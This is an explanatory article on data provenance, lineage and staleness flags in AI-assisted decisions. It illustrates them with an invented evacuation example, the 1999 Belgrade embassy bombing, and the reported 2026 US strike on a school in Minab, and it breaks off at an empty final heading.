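# Data Provenance and Lineage Auditing for High-Stakes AI Recommendations

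## What provenance, lineage and record age mean

Data provenance is the account of where a piece of data came from, including who produced it, when, and how. Data lineage is the path the data then took, through copies, merges and calculations, until someone used it. Both matter to any organisation that acts on recommendations from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The system uses records, documents, sensor readings and estimates that other people and machines produced, often years earlier and for another purpose. Its recommendations usually come without this history, and an audit is an organised attempt to recover it.

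A record's history matters most when a mistake can't be undone. Frankel (2026) wrote in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* that the 28 February 2026 attack on a school in Minab was the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Sgourdou (2026), relaying CNN in *HuffPost Greece*, wrote that US military personnel had ignored warnings about old data in the database.

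People who work with data disagree about how provenance and lineage differ. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) dates "data lineage" to the 1990s and treats provenance as a broader idea that came later. Ikeda and Widom, in *Panda*, use the words as near-synonyms. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat lineage as part of provenance, in which they also include ownership, custody and legal rights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the terms in its draft Privacy Framework 1.1 (2025), where provenance is information about the source of data and lineage is the history of its processing. NIST's glossary entry for *provenance* is much broader and covers the whole chronology of a system's origin, ownership, location and changes.

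The narrow meanings are the useful ones for an audit, because an organisation can have good provenance and no lineage, or the reverse. An invented example illustrates this.

### Building B

On 1 June 2026, a river is rising, and a city's AI system ranks buildings by how soon crews should evacuate them. For building B, it uses a ten-minute-old river gauge reading and an estimate of how many people are inside. A separate model produced that estimate in January from the city's building register. The register lists B as a warehouse, so the estimate is low and B ranks near the bottom.

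| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 March 2014 | An inspector visits building B and sees a warehouse |
| 2 April 2014 | A clerk types the entry into the register |
| 9 May 2023 | The city copies the register to a new system |
| 3 January 2026 | A model calculates the occupancy estimate from the entry |
| 1 June 2026 | The AI system ranks B for evacuation |

On 1 June, the estimate is 149 days old, but it is based on what an inspector saw more than twelve years earlier. Nothing done to the record since the inspection added new information about B. Someone who checks only the estimate's age could therefore think it is recent enough for a figure about a building.

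The entry's provenance is the inspector, the visit and the day in March 2014. Its lineage is the chain from that visit through the typing, copying and calculation. The city might have the inspector's signed report on file without knowing that the evacuation ranking depends on it. Or it might have a complete log of every copy made since the clerk typed the entry, but no record of where the clerk got the word "warehouse".

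### Three dates on one record

The observation date is when someone or something last looked at the fact that a record describes. The entry date is when someone typed, copied or loaded the record into a given system. Building B has one observation date, in March 2014, and two entry dates, one for each system. The review date is when someone last approved the record, with or without fresh evidence, and Building B has no review date. If an official had approved the whole register in 2025 without new inspections, B would have a 2025 review date, but its observation date would still be March 2014.

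A file's timestamp usually shows only the date of entry. A computer can automatically record when a file or a table row changed, but it cannot do the same for an event such as an inspector's visit. To preserve the date of the visit, somebody has to create a field for it, somebody has to fill it in, and the field has to survive each later move to a new system.

Database designers have long made a related distinction between a fact's valid time, the period during which it holds in the world, and its transaction time, when the database recorded it. Recording an observation date requires less knowledge than recording valid time, because a person only has to know when they looked. If the owner of B turned it into flats in 2019, the valid time of "warehouse" ended that year, but nobody at the city would have known to record an end date.

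Real registers often don't record when someone observed the facts in them. The US government keeps an inventory of all the country's structures larger than 450 square feet. The Department of Homeland Security's *USA Structures* page lists its purposes as flood insurance mitigation and emergency preparedness and response, which is close to the work of the invented city. The public data layer, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and FEMA's *USA_Structures*, has two date fields for each building, one for the overhead image and one for production. It also has fields for the building's use, but none for when that use was established. The image date can show when a roof had a given outline, but the information about use came mostly from other datasets, such as land-parcel records, which have their own ages. The layer as a whole had its last data edit on 10 September 2024 and its last edit of any kind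 on 15 October 2024, but neither is an observation date.

OpenStreetMap, the free world map that volunteers edit, has a better scheme in principle. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:survey:date* page describes a tag for the date when a feature was last surveyed or verified in person. A more general tag, check_date, does not specify that the check was a survey, so it is closer to a review date. The survey tag is optional, and the wiki advises mappers to add it only where the date is useful to others, as with a hiking route. The automatic timestamp is a poor substitute. In a comment on OpenStreetMap's *Changeset* 137035944, the mapper SK53 complained that well-intentioned edits move the last edit date forward for little value and make it harder to spot what does need a local check. The invented city did the same to its own register in May 2023.

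How long a record stays reliable depends on the fact it records. A day-old gauge reading is useless in a flood, but a building's use may stay the same for decades. An organisation therefore has to set a time limit for each type of record. A legacy record is one still in use whose content nobody has checked against the world within that limit, and it should carry a warning called a staleness flag. Suppose the city allows five years for a building's use. The entry for B has then been overdue since March 2019, counting from the inspection. It would pass if the city counted from 2023, when the entry was copied.

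### Four ways an input goes wrong

Record age is a proxy for whether an input is wrong, which is what the city wants to know. An input can go wrong in four ways, and a staleness flag addresses only one of them.

A record can become wrong because the world has changed. An inspector's 2014 entry for a building was correct until the owner put in flats in 2019, and nobody updated it. An age limit will catch this if it runs from the observation date, but it will also flag many old entries that are still true, and somebody has to check those too.

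An age limit cannot catch a source that was wrong from the start. If the inspector was at the building next door by mistake, the entry was false on the day the clerk typed it, but it would have looked fresh for five years. To find the error, someone has to compare the entry with evidence that does not come from the same visit. Comparing the new system with the old register would show full agreement, because one is a copy of the other. This is a circular check, which compares a record with another derived from it and so cannot find the error.

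Sometimes an organisation has corrected a record, but the correction has not reached the copies. Suppose a second inspector visited B in 2024 and a clerk corrected the old register, which one department still uses. The copy from May 2023 still lists B as a "warehouse", and the occupancy model uses that copy. To address this problem, NIST's draft framework includes the outcome that an organisation can communicate corrections and deletions to others who handle the data, but the outcome does not specify how.

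Finally, a calculation can distort correct input data. Ikeda and Widom illustrate their system with a fictitious mail-order firm, ClothCo, which merges customer lists and predicts what will sell. One French list omits the word "France" from its addresses. The deduplication step classes any customer not identified as living in Europe as American, and the next step, which converts addresses to a standard US format, adds "Texas". Customers in Paris, France, are therefore recorded as living in Paris, Texas, and the firm's forecast lists a cowboy hat as its top seller.

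Distortions in data are often hard to see. Darapaneni and colleagues run a real heart disease dataset through a small pipeline that fills in missing values, and the cleaned table contains six values that nobody observed. A lineage graph shows that the table came from the filling-in step, but a doctor or a model given only the table would treat those six values as measurements.

### Tracing backward and forward

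An auditor can trace lineage backward, to find the inputs that contributed to a given output, or forward, to find the outputs that derive from a given input. *Provenance for Generalized Map and Reduce Workflows* (Ikeda, Park and Widom, 2011) defines backward and forward tracing this way.

The ClothCo story uses both backward and forward tracing. An analyst sees the cowboy hat and traces it back to a large set of predictions for individual customers. Most of the customers who supposedly want the hat live in Paris, Texas, a town of 25,000 people. Tracing further back shows that most of their records passed through the American address step, although they came from a French list. The analyst inserts a small module that appends "France" to the addresses on that list. Forward tracing then identifies the predictions that the change could affect, and the firm recalculates only those.

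That audit began only because an absurd result prompted it. Building B's ranking gives no such clue, because a warehouse near the bottom of an evacuation list looks reasonable. Nobody has a reason to start a backward trace unless the city requires one before crews act on the ranking.

A trace, if someone starts one, runs from the ranking back to the January estimate, then to the entry in the new system, the original entry and the inspector's visit. It can be completed only if every step left a record. If the 2023 copy left out the observation date, the trace stops at 9 May 2023 and B looks three years old.

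Forward tracing starts from a bad entry and finds everything that used it. Suppose a firefighter reports on 1 June that B is full of flats. Moving B up the evacuation ranking fixes that recommendation, but the same bad entry may also have gone into a schedule of fire inspections or a plan for emergency shelters. A backward trace from the ranking would never reach those.

Ikeda and Widom describe a further operation, refresh, which checks whether a derived result is still valid and recalculates it if it is not. In their example, after ClothCo has fixed its French addresses, a celebrity starts wearing cowboy hats and sales soar. The firm's database of buying patterns changes, so the old forecast needs another run. Refresh works there because the database recorded the change. It would not help with building B, because the register has not changed since 2023. A new run of the occupancy model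 would return the same low estimate with today's date on it.

There are also limits to how finely data can be traced. Simple database operations, such as adding up a column by category, can be traced automatically to single records. Ikeda and Widom point out that opaque steps, such as private code, can be traced this way only if they record which inputs went into which outputs as they run or provide a procedure for working that out later. Storing every link takes a lot of space, so they also consider recording links only between whole datasets. For the city, this would show only that the occupancy estimates came from the building register, which is accurate but doesn't help anyone decide about B.

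### Training inputs and inputs at the time of use

Data enters an AI system at two times. Before the model goes into service, developers use training inputs, which are examples, to set its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Inputs at the time of use are whatever the system reads when it produces a recommendation. The occupancy model learned from thousands of other buildings how many people a warehouse tends to hold, and in January it read the entry for B. An error in that entry spoils the estimate for B, while wrong training data about warehouses would skew the estimate for every warehouse in the city.

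Training and use call for different records. For training, Darapaneni and colleagues list records such as the run's settings, the model version and the exact version of each data file. For use, they concentrate on systems with retrieval, which fetch documents for a language model to read before it answers. Each answer depends on the prompt, the retrieved text, the template that combines the two, and the model's configuration, and they want all four recorded. The log should also show which passages the system fetched, which documents they came from, their similarity scores and the access rules that applied. All of this is lineage, and a log could contain all of it without showing when anyone last saw building B.

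If the entry for B is wrong, the city can correct it and rerun the ranking within minutes, but correcting a training file doesn't change the model until the developers retrain it. An auditor also can't normally trace one estimate back to one training example, because all the examples together shaped the same parameters. The auditor can hope to establish only that a certain version of the model learned from a certain version of a dataset. Even that is often impossible for large language models, because developers train them on trillions of words and word fragments from web crawls, books and code, and Darapaneni and colleagues note that in most cases these sources have little documentation.

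On 1 June, a city official cannot change what the occupancy model learned. To find out when someone last looked at building B, the official needs only one query if the register kept the date, or a phone call or visit if it did not.

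## The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, a US bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring at least 20. NATO was then bombing Yugoslavia over its government's repression in Kosovo. The crew hit its assigned target, which US planners believed was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that bought equipment for the military.

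Most of the public account of the error comes from three US officials. Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, explained it to the Chinese government in *Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering on June 17* (1999). CIA director George Tenet and deputy secretary of defense John Hamre testified to the House intelligence committee on 22 July, Tenet in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) and Hamre in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (1999). China rejects their account.

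### From an address to coordinates

CIA officers began to consider the directorate as a target in March 1999. They had its correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but they needed coordinates to aim the bombs, so in mid-April an intelligence officer looked for the address on three maps. Pickering described the contents of those maps to the Chinese government.

| Map | Directorate headquarters | Chinese embassy |
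|---|---|---|
| Local commercial map, 1989 | Not shown | Map predates the embassy's move in 1996 |
| Local commercial map, 1996 | Not shown | Not shown at the old or the new site |
| US government map, 1997 | Not shown | Shown at the old site, with an unnamed building at the new one |

The officer then estimated the position with a method soldiers use in the field to locate distant objects. The officer started with two hotels and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, which had known street addresses and stood about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti, applied their street numbers to the points where the lines crossed it, and used the resulting pattern to estimate where number 2 should be.

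This method works only if parallel streets share a numbering system, keep odd and even numbers on the same sides, and continue the same sequence when a street changes its name. Several of these assumptions were wrong. The building the officer picked was the embassy, on a side street some 300 metres from the directorate.

The coordinates were about three weeks old when the bombs fell, so an age limit would not have caught the mistake. As with the French customers who ended up in Texas, a calculation had distorted a correct input. In the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999), when a reporter asked whether the target rested on a single source, an official said it did not. The official later explained that multiple sources had given the correct street address. But none of them had tied that address to a particular building.

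### How an estimate became a fact

The CIA reviewed the target in three meetings. Nobody at these meetings presented or questioned the method used to locate it, so, in Tenet's words, the misidentification "took on the mantle of fact". The target package the CIA sent out contained no warning about the location. Reviewers at the US military's European Command and at the Joint Staff in the Pentagon therefore assumed the location was accurate.

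Officers who approved a target asked whether it was legitimate, what destroying it would achieve and how to limit harm to its surroundings. They did not normally ask whether analysts had located it correctly. Hamre testified that senior officers would have questioned the location if the target folder had included the method the analyst used to find it. His claim is hypothetical but plausible, because an officer did not have to know Belgrade to see that a method for rough navigation was unfit for locating one office building in a city. No AI system was involved, but the officers had the same problem as someone who receives an AI recommendation without its history.

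The CIA had never before assembled a complete target package by itself, and it had no written procedure for doing so. It sent this one to the Pentagon and European Command at the same time. Hamre told the hearing that the review due in Washington did not take place. What looked like a complete package then arrived from the field, and the people responsible for approving it took it at face value. Tenet said that "everybody assumed someone else would validate it" and that he would have approved it himself.

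According to the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999), one group of analysts followed the messages about the directorate but did not take part, because they had no special knowledge that would have let them correct the mistake.

### The circular check

European Command did check the coordinates. Its staff compared the target data sheet with an entry that an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), which made the US government's maps, had put into a database. Tenet and Pickering both called this process circular. In outline, it went like this:

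1. The intelligence officer estimates a position for Bulevar Umetnosti 2.
2. An analyst enters that position in the database as the directorate's headquarters.
3. The target data sheet gives the same position.
4. A reviewer compares the sheet with the database and finds a match.

The sheet and the database would have matched whichever building the officer had picked, so the match was no evidence that the building was correct. A reviewer who had given the location a 90% chance of being correct before the match should still have given it 90% afterward.

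The comparison could have caught a copying error, such as a mistyped digit, but reviewers treated it as a check on the location itself. Checking the location required an independent source, such as a person who had been to the building. Tenet acknowledged that people at the CIA and the Defense Department knew where the embassy was, and that nobody consulted them.

### The list of places not to bomb

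Planners also checked each target against a no-strike list of embassies, hospitals, schools and places of worship. This check used other data, but every database that contained the Chinese embassy still placed it at its pre-1996 site, about four miles away. As Pickering explained, the target and no-strike databases did not have independent origins, so the outdated location appeared in several of them. Consulting them all would not have revealed the error.

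Satellite pictures showed no flags, seals or other markings of an embassy. The planners noticed an athletic facility near the target, and Hamre told the hearing that this was one reason for attacking at midnight, when nobody would be using it.

The maps' dates made their information seem more current than it was. The 1997 map was dated after the embassy's move, but the information on it was from before the move. At the Department of Defense briefing, a reporter recalled hearing that the map dated from 1992 and had been reviewed in 1997 and 1998. If so, both reviews took place after the move, and neither added the new site. As with building B, an age limit could have flagged the record only if it measured age from the observation date.

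The correct address was in the phone book and on the official list of diplomats, and US officials had visited the building. A 1997 intelligence report also gave it, but the report was mainly about something else, and nobody entered the address in a database. When a reporter at the May briefing asked who was responsible for reporting that an embassy had moved, the official said "Anybody." Tenet said that the databases existed to catalogue targets, so foreign embassies received little attention. The United States kept better records of its own embassies because it might have to evacuate them.

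Accurate databases would have exposed the mistake, as Tenet thought, but only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy. If the officer's estimate had landed on an ordinary office block, even a perfect no-strike list might not have included it. A note in the folder about how the officer estimated the location would have given reviewers a reason to recheck it, whatever the building was.

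### One officer's doubts

One intelligence officer did have independent information. The target was not part of his job, but he heard about it by chance and remembered seeing, a few years earlier, that the directorate was a block away from the chosen building. On Tuesday 4 May, he telephoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target. That evening he found information that supported his memory, but he did not pass it on before he left for training on 6 May. He did not yet know that the directorate was on the target list.

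He returned on the afternoon of Friday 7 May and learned the strike was due that night. He could not reach the first officer, and a second officer in Naples told him the aircraft was already on its way. People in Europe, according to Tenet, understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate and was a legitimate target. Nobody took the problem to a senior manager.

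Officers at the military headquarters had the authority to stop a strike, and Hamre said they had used it several times during the campaign. They did not use it here because nobody thought the call gave them grounds to. The caller never suspected that the building was an embassy. Julian Dixon, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the system would still have failed even if the caller had succeeded, because he had become involved almost by accident.

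### China's rejection of the account

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) lists five objections. China argued that the United States must have known where the embassy was and knew the layout of foreign missions in Belgrade. It called the use of an army field method illogical and the failure of every review inconceivable. It also asserted that the US databases were frequently updated and clearly separated targets from protected sites.

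Press reports gave other grounds for suspicion. *Two Victims in U.S. Raid Reportedly Were Spies* (Schmitt, 1999) cited American officials and a Western diplomat who said that the bombs had destroyed the embassy's intelligence-gathering centre and that two of the three dead, all of whom China identified as journalists, were intelligence officers. According to FAIR's *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, the London *Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken* reported that NATO military sources alleged the United States had deliberately bombed the embassy because it was transmitting Yugoslav army radio signals.

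Pickering replied that the United States had no motive, since it wanted better relations with China and needed Chinese support at the United Nations for a settlement in Kosovo. He also argued that a conspiracy was hard to reconcile with errors in three separate areas, some dating back to 1997. The House committee's staff conducted interviews and reviewed the original targeting documents, and its chairman, Porter Goss, concluded that nobody involved had believed the target was the embassy. The *New York Times* also investigated and found no evidence of a deliberate attack. In These Times (2000) quotes that finding but describes the article as conveying doubt about the official denials.

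China's first objection is partly right. Pickering conceded that many US officials knew where the embassy was, but this does not show that the people choosing targets knew. The public evidence favours the view that the bombing was an error, although almost all the details of how the checks failed come from the US government. The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the deaths and injuries and $28 million for property damage. China continued to demand a fuller investigation and severe punishment of those responsible.

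### Why nobody updated the databases

Tenet said that keeping databases current was widely seen as "low visibility, unrewarding, and unappreciated" work. Agencies often cut it first when resources were tight, and their leaders paid attention to it only occasionally, usually in reaction to a problem. He mainly blamed the agencies for diverting people and attention from maintenance to current operations for too long, rather than a shortage of money.

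The officials at the May briefing had emphasized budget cuts more. Tenet's explanation fits this case better, because a clerk could have entered the embassy's new address in 1996 at almost no cost. But nobody was planning to bomb Belgrade that year, and the clerk's manager would have had more urgent work to assign.

The committee also disagreed with Tenet about how much attention Yugoslavia had received. Nancy Pelosi, a committee member, said an agency had blamed the poor database on Yugoslavia having the lowest intelligence priority. Tenet "vehemently" disagreed, saying the Balkans had been a top priority for years. He later conceded that the database might not have received the same priority. Both could be right, because an agency can follow a country's politics closely and still let its list of buildings go out of date.

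Tenet already knew two months before the bombing that the databases were a problem. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reported that Tenet's strategy of March 1999 had called for agencies to maintain accurate databases continuously, instead of updating them only after a crisis began.

### The promised corrections

At the hearing, Tenet announced that NIMA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had set up rapid procedures for critical updates. Government agencies would report whenever a foreign embassy opened or moved, and in future conflicts the United States would ask other governments to help locate their buildings. He also wanted people who knew a city, such as the CIA's station chief and the defence attaché, to sign off on what a satellite picture showed.

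Hamre suggested that each target folder describe how analysts had located the target, with a higher standard for city offices than for something as recognisable as an oil refinery. He was more cautious about asking people with local knowledge to inspect every target, saying that the military had processed 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 Gulf War.

There is some evidence of action in the first year. Pickering said in June 1999 that the United States had already updated its databases and published new maps of Belgrade showing no-strike sites. Lewis, writing in *Flight International* about the Pentagon's report to Congress on the war, noted that procedures now existed for making critical no-strike updates quickly. But the databases at both agencies still needed an overhaul. In May 2000, a senior military intelligence official told Hess that cooperation between agencies had improved slightly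 but had a long way to go.

Swan (2000) reported in *CIA-Embassy* that the CIA had also dismissed one mid-level employee and punished six others, including four managers. A lawyer for one of them called the men scapegoats for a failure of the system. The punishments may have made officers more careful about locating targets, but they did not make anyone responsible for keeping addresses up to date.

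By 2000, the US government had new procedures, according mostly to its own statements. Those statements are little evidence of whether staff kept following the procedures once the embassy was no longer in the news. The new reporting duty covered only embassies. For other protected places, the United States promised only to seek help from governments and organisations in finding them. A new school, such as the one US forces struck in Minab in 2026, would not have triggered a report.

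## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. The school stood beside Revolutionary Guard navy buildings, on land that had once been part of the navy's base. The missiles hit the building that officers had selected, but the information about it was years out of date. This error differed from the one in Belgrade in 1999, when US officers started with a correct address but calculated the wrong position.

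The US Department of Defense had not published its inquiry by late October 2026. Satellite images show how the building changed, but most of the public account of events inside the US military comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

| Date | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | The building is part of the naval base | Satellite images |
| 2013 to 2016 | A fence goes up between the building and the base | Satellite images |
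| 2019 | A US analyst notes changes at the site in a tool with no link to the target database | Press report on the inquiry |
| After 2019 | Reviewers look at the target again and leave the entry unchanged | Press report on the inquiry |
| Shortly before the strike | Senior officers receive warnings that target intelligence is years old | Three anonymous sources |
| 28 February 2026 | US missiles hit the school | Video, satellite images and anonymous officials |

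### From naval base to school

The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that the fence had appeared between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building were gone, and the building had three new public entrances. A sports field and other play areas had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. CNN also saw the fence and a separate entrance in images from 2016, according to the news site Common Dreams.

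Officials told the *Times* that the building had not always been a school and that they did not know exactly when the school had opened. As with the flats in building B, nobody had recorded the date when the old description stopped being true. But anyone who looked for the school could have found it. Reuters reporters found its website and social media accounts, according to Air Force Times. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that they also found it in Iranian business listings.

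In 2019, a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a *Los Angeles Times* report, the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The note never reached commanders. *The Decoder*'s headline describes it as a note that the building was a school, but the article mentions only that the analyst flagged changes.

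The failure was worse than the uncorrected copy in the building B example, because the analyst's correction did not even reach the authoritative record.

Reviewers looked at the building several times, but nobody updated the database. In a July letter to defense secretary Pete Hegseth, US senator Kaine (2026) complained that the department had kept revalidating the school as a military target after the analyst raised concerns. Kaine took the analyst's story from press reports, so the letter does not independently confirm it. If the story is right, the entry kept getting new review dates while its observation date stayed the same.

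The military reportedly limited how long such records could go without review. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) target analyst, who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required analysts to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. The fence was up by 2016, so the last valid observation of a military building there dates from that year or earlier. Counted from that observation, even a five-year limit had expired by 2021, though the entry could still have been within the limit on the day of the strike if the count started from a later review.

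According to *The Decoder*, the *Times* also reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. Images from about 2019 would already have shown the fence and the separate entrance, so their age cannot fully explain the error. Somebody either kept the "military" label without checking it against those images, or checked and missed the changes.

### How many people died

At the end of the first day, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably an undercount, a Minab resident told the Associated Press (The Philadelphia Inquirer, July 2026). By 11 March, Iranian officials were reporting at least 175 deaths. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, CNN's Zachary Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

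Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that the Minab prosecutor's final count is lower, at 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Woodcock and Dorsey report at least 157 dead, also including 120 schoolchildren, and at least 95 wounded. In September, Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including 123 children, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026).

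The prosecutor's figure is probably the best available. He listed the victims by category and, as an Iranian official, had no obvious reason to give a lower toll than state media had. The small differences between the later counts remain unexplained.

### The database behind the target list

The DIA keeps the military's authoritative records of foreign facilities in the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. The agency is supposed to replace it with a more automated system, MARS, but *The Decoder* reports that the transition is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

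The Minab entry was not an isolated case. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, and in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly and referred to the thorough analysis by the agency's assigned analysts.

According to the New York Times' sources, the DIA passed on a "target coding" that labelled the school as military, and officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, used the agency's outdated data to create the strike coordinates. Those officers were responsible for checking what they received. When DIA data was old, intelligence officers were also supposed to verify the target with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the successor to the mapping agency involved in the Belgrade error.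 In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

Analysts could also check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command had reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started target vetting.

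Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. The former DIA analyst said staff routinely warned senior personnel that records had gone years without review, and that leaders considered the level of maintenance acceptable. He said Iran had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and analysts had fully developed only a small fraction of them.

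Leaders might have accepted this because of the workload. Rechecking 200,000 facilities every five years would mean checking about 110 every day of the year for one country. The rule covered only developed targets, so the required work was much smaller, but the analyst said the agency had fallen far behind even on those.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI for targeting, called targeting a dying career field. He said it had withered during two decades of counterterrorism and that he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs in 2017. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

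A working MARS might have helped, but only if it had carried the 2019 note to the target entry and somebody had acted on the note. Automation would also have delivered the wrong label faster to everyone who used it.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System is a targeting and intelligence platform that Palantir Technologies built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. It combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, according to Air Force Times. It classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike plans. Officers can do in minutes what used to take hours or days, according to Albergotti, and large language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for them.

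CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 11 March that Central Command had hit 5,500 targets.

Accounts conflict on how much AI contributed to choosing those targets. *The Decoder* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok, a language model from xAI, generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets struck in 96 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

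None of these figures shows that an AI system proposed the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in a letter on 12 March whether one had. The former military officials Albergotti interviewed thought the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, which planners select in advance. It had probably come from a list that the military had compiled over decades and military lawyers reviewed. If so, the error need not have come from Maven, because analysts had recorded the school as a naval building long before the strike.

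Maven could still have affected what happened to that record. When software merges many sources, an officer can see that an entry is old only if its date or a warning appears on screen with the target. Otherwise, a recent satellite picture of a missile launcher and a decade-old description of a building can look equally current.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

Unlike the target folder in Belgrade, the data on Iranian targets reportedly carried warnings. In July, three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Cohen later described these as warnings in critical databases that information about potential targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school.

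Two of the sources said that commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. All of this testimony is anonymous. If it is accurate, the staleness flag worked and people overrode it. The missing link to the 2019 note would then not have been decisive on its own, because commanders could have asked for a new look at an old record without knowing what the analyst had seen.

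The warnings may have been too general to help much. CNN's sources said they covered potential targets in Iran, and the legal scholar Adil Haque, responding to the report, said that intelligence on many targets was more than a decade old. If most entries on a list carry the same warning, an officer learns that the list is unreliable but not which building to check first. A useful warning would have identified targets that were last observed long ago and whose use could easily have changed, such as a plain building at the edge of a base.

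Commanders had a reason to strike quickly, because delay at the start of a war gives the enemy time to move missiles, aircraft and people. That reason was weaker for buildings, which can't move. Officers could have struck the mobile targets first and held off on the old, fixed ones until somebody had looked at them.

Checking every target might not have taken very long. If an analyst needed two hours to compare one target with a current image, a figure invented for illustration, the 1,000 targets struck on the first day would have required 2,000 hours of work, or 20 hours each for 100 analysts. According to the *Times*, the two intelligence agencies have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts posted to the military's regional and other major commands. A thorough check could take much longer, but the United States and Israel started this war and had some choice about when.

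### The unpublished inquiry

US officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible for the strike, according to Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), an Iranian state media report that cites officials involved in the inquiry. A week after the strike, President Donald Trump was still blaming Iran, saying its munitions were inaccurate. By then the military had finished the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit, and these pointed to the United States.

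In the third stage, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence, which is close to a backward trace. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the Pentagon's separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources said they could have.

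A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted findings in April, which Central Command then held. The US official told Cohen that the delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. The sources also said that only a handful of officers could see what witnesses had told investigators, although commanders who were still striking Iran could have used that information to avoid mistakes. Those commanders were using the same targeting database. An organisation that finds a serious error in one record should trace which other decisions the error could have affected and warn the people using them, as intelligence agencies do when they send recall notices for bad reports.

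Congress kept asking for the findings. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported one such demand on 13 July. On 24 July, Kaine asked what formal procedures existed for analysts to report concerns about a target and for others to review it afterwards. These were good questions, because any response to the analyst's note had apparently depended on somebody else finding it.

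In September, Bloomberg published an account of the inquiry, citing officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists the causes they named: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. It adds that the military relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours. The title goes further than the evidence, since AI was one of the four causes they named. Vedomosti gives a similar list but also relies on Bloomberg, so it does not independently confirm the causes.

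After the Pentagon expanded its work on preventing civilian harm under President Joe Biden, its teams helped commanders check that targets were military and draw up no-strike lists that included schools. Hegseth cut these teams by 90%, according to Michigan Public (2026). A larger team might still have missed the school, but checking for schools would have been part of its job.

On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Crust News relayed this and added that the report had been almost finished for months. On 20 October, Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and that the Pentagon would release the results when the time came, as Hui (2026) reported for China's Xinhua news agency.

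### Human error, speed or command failure

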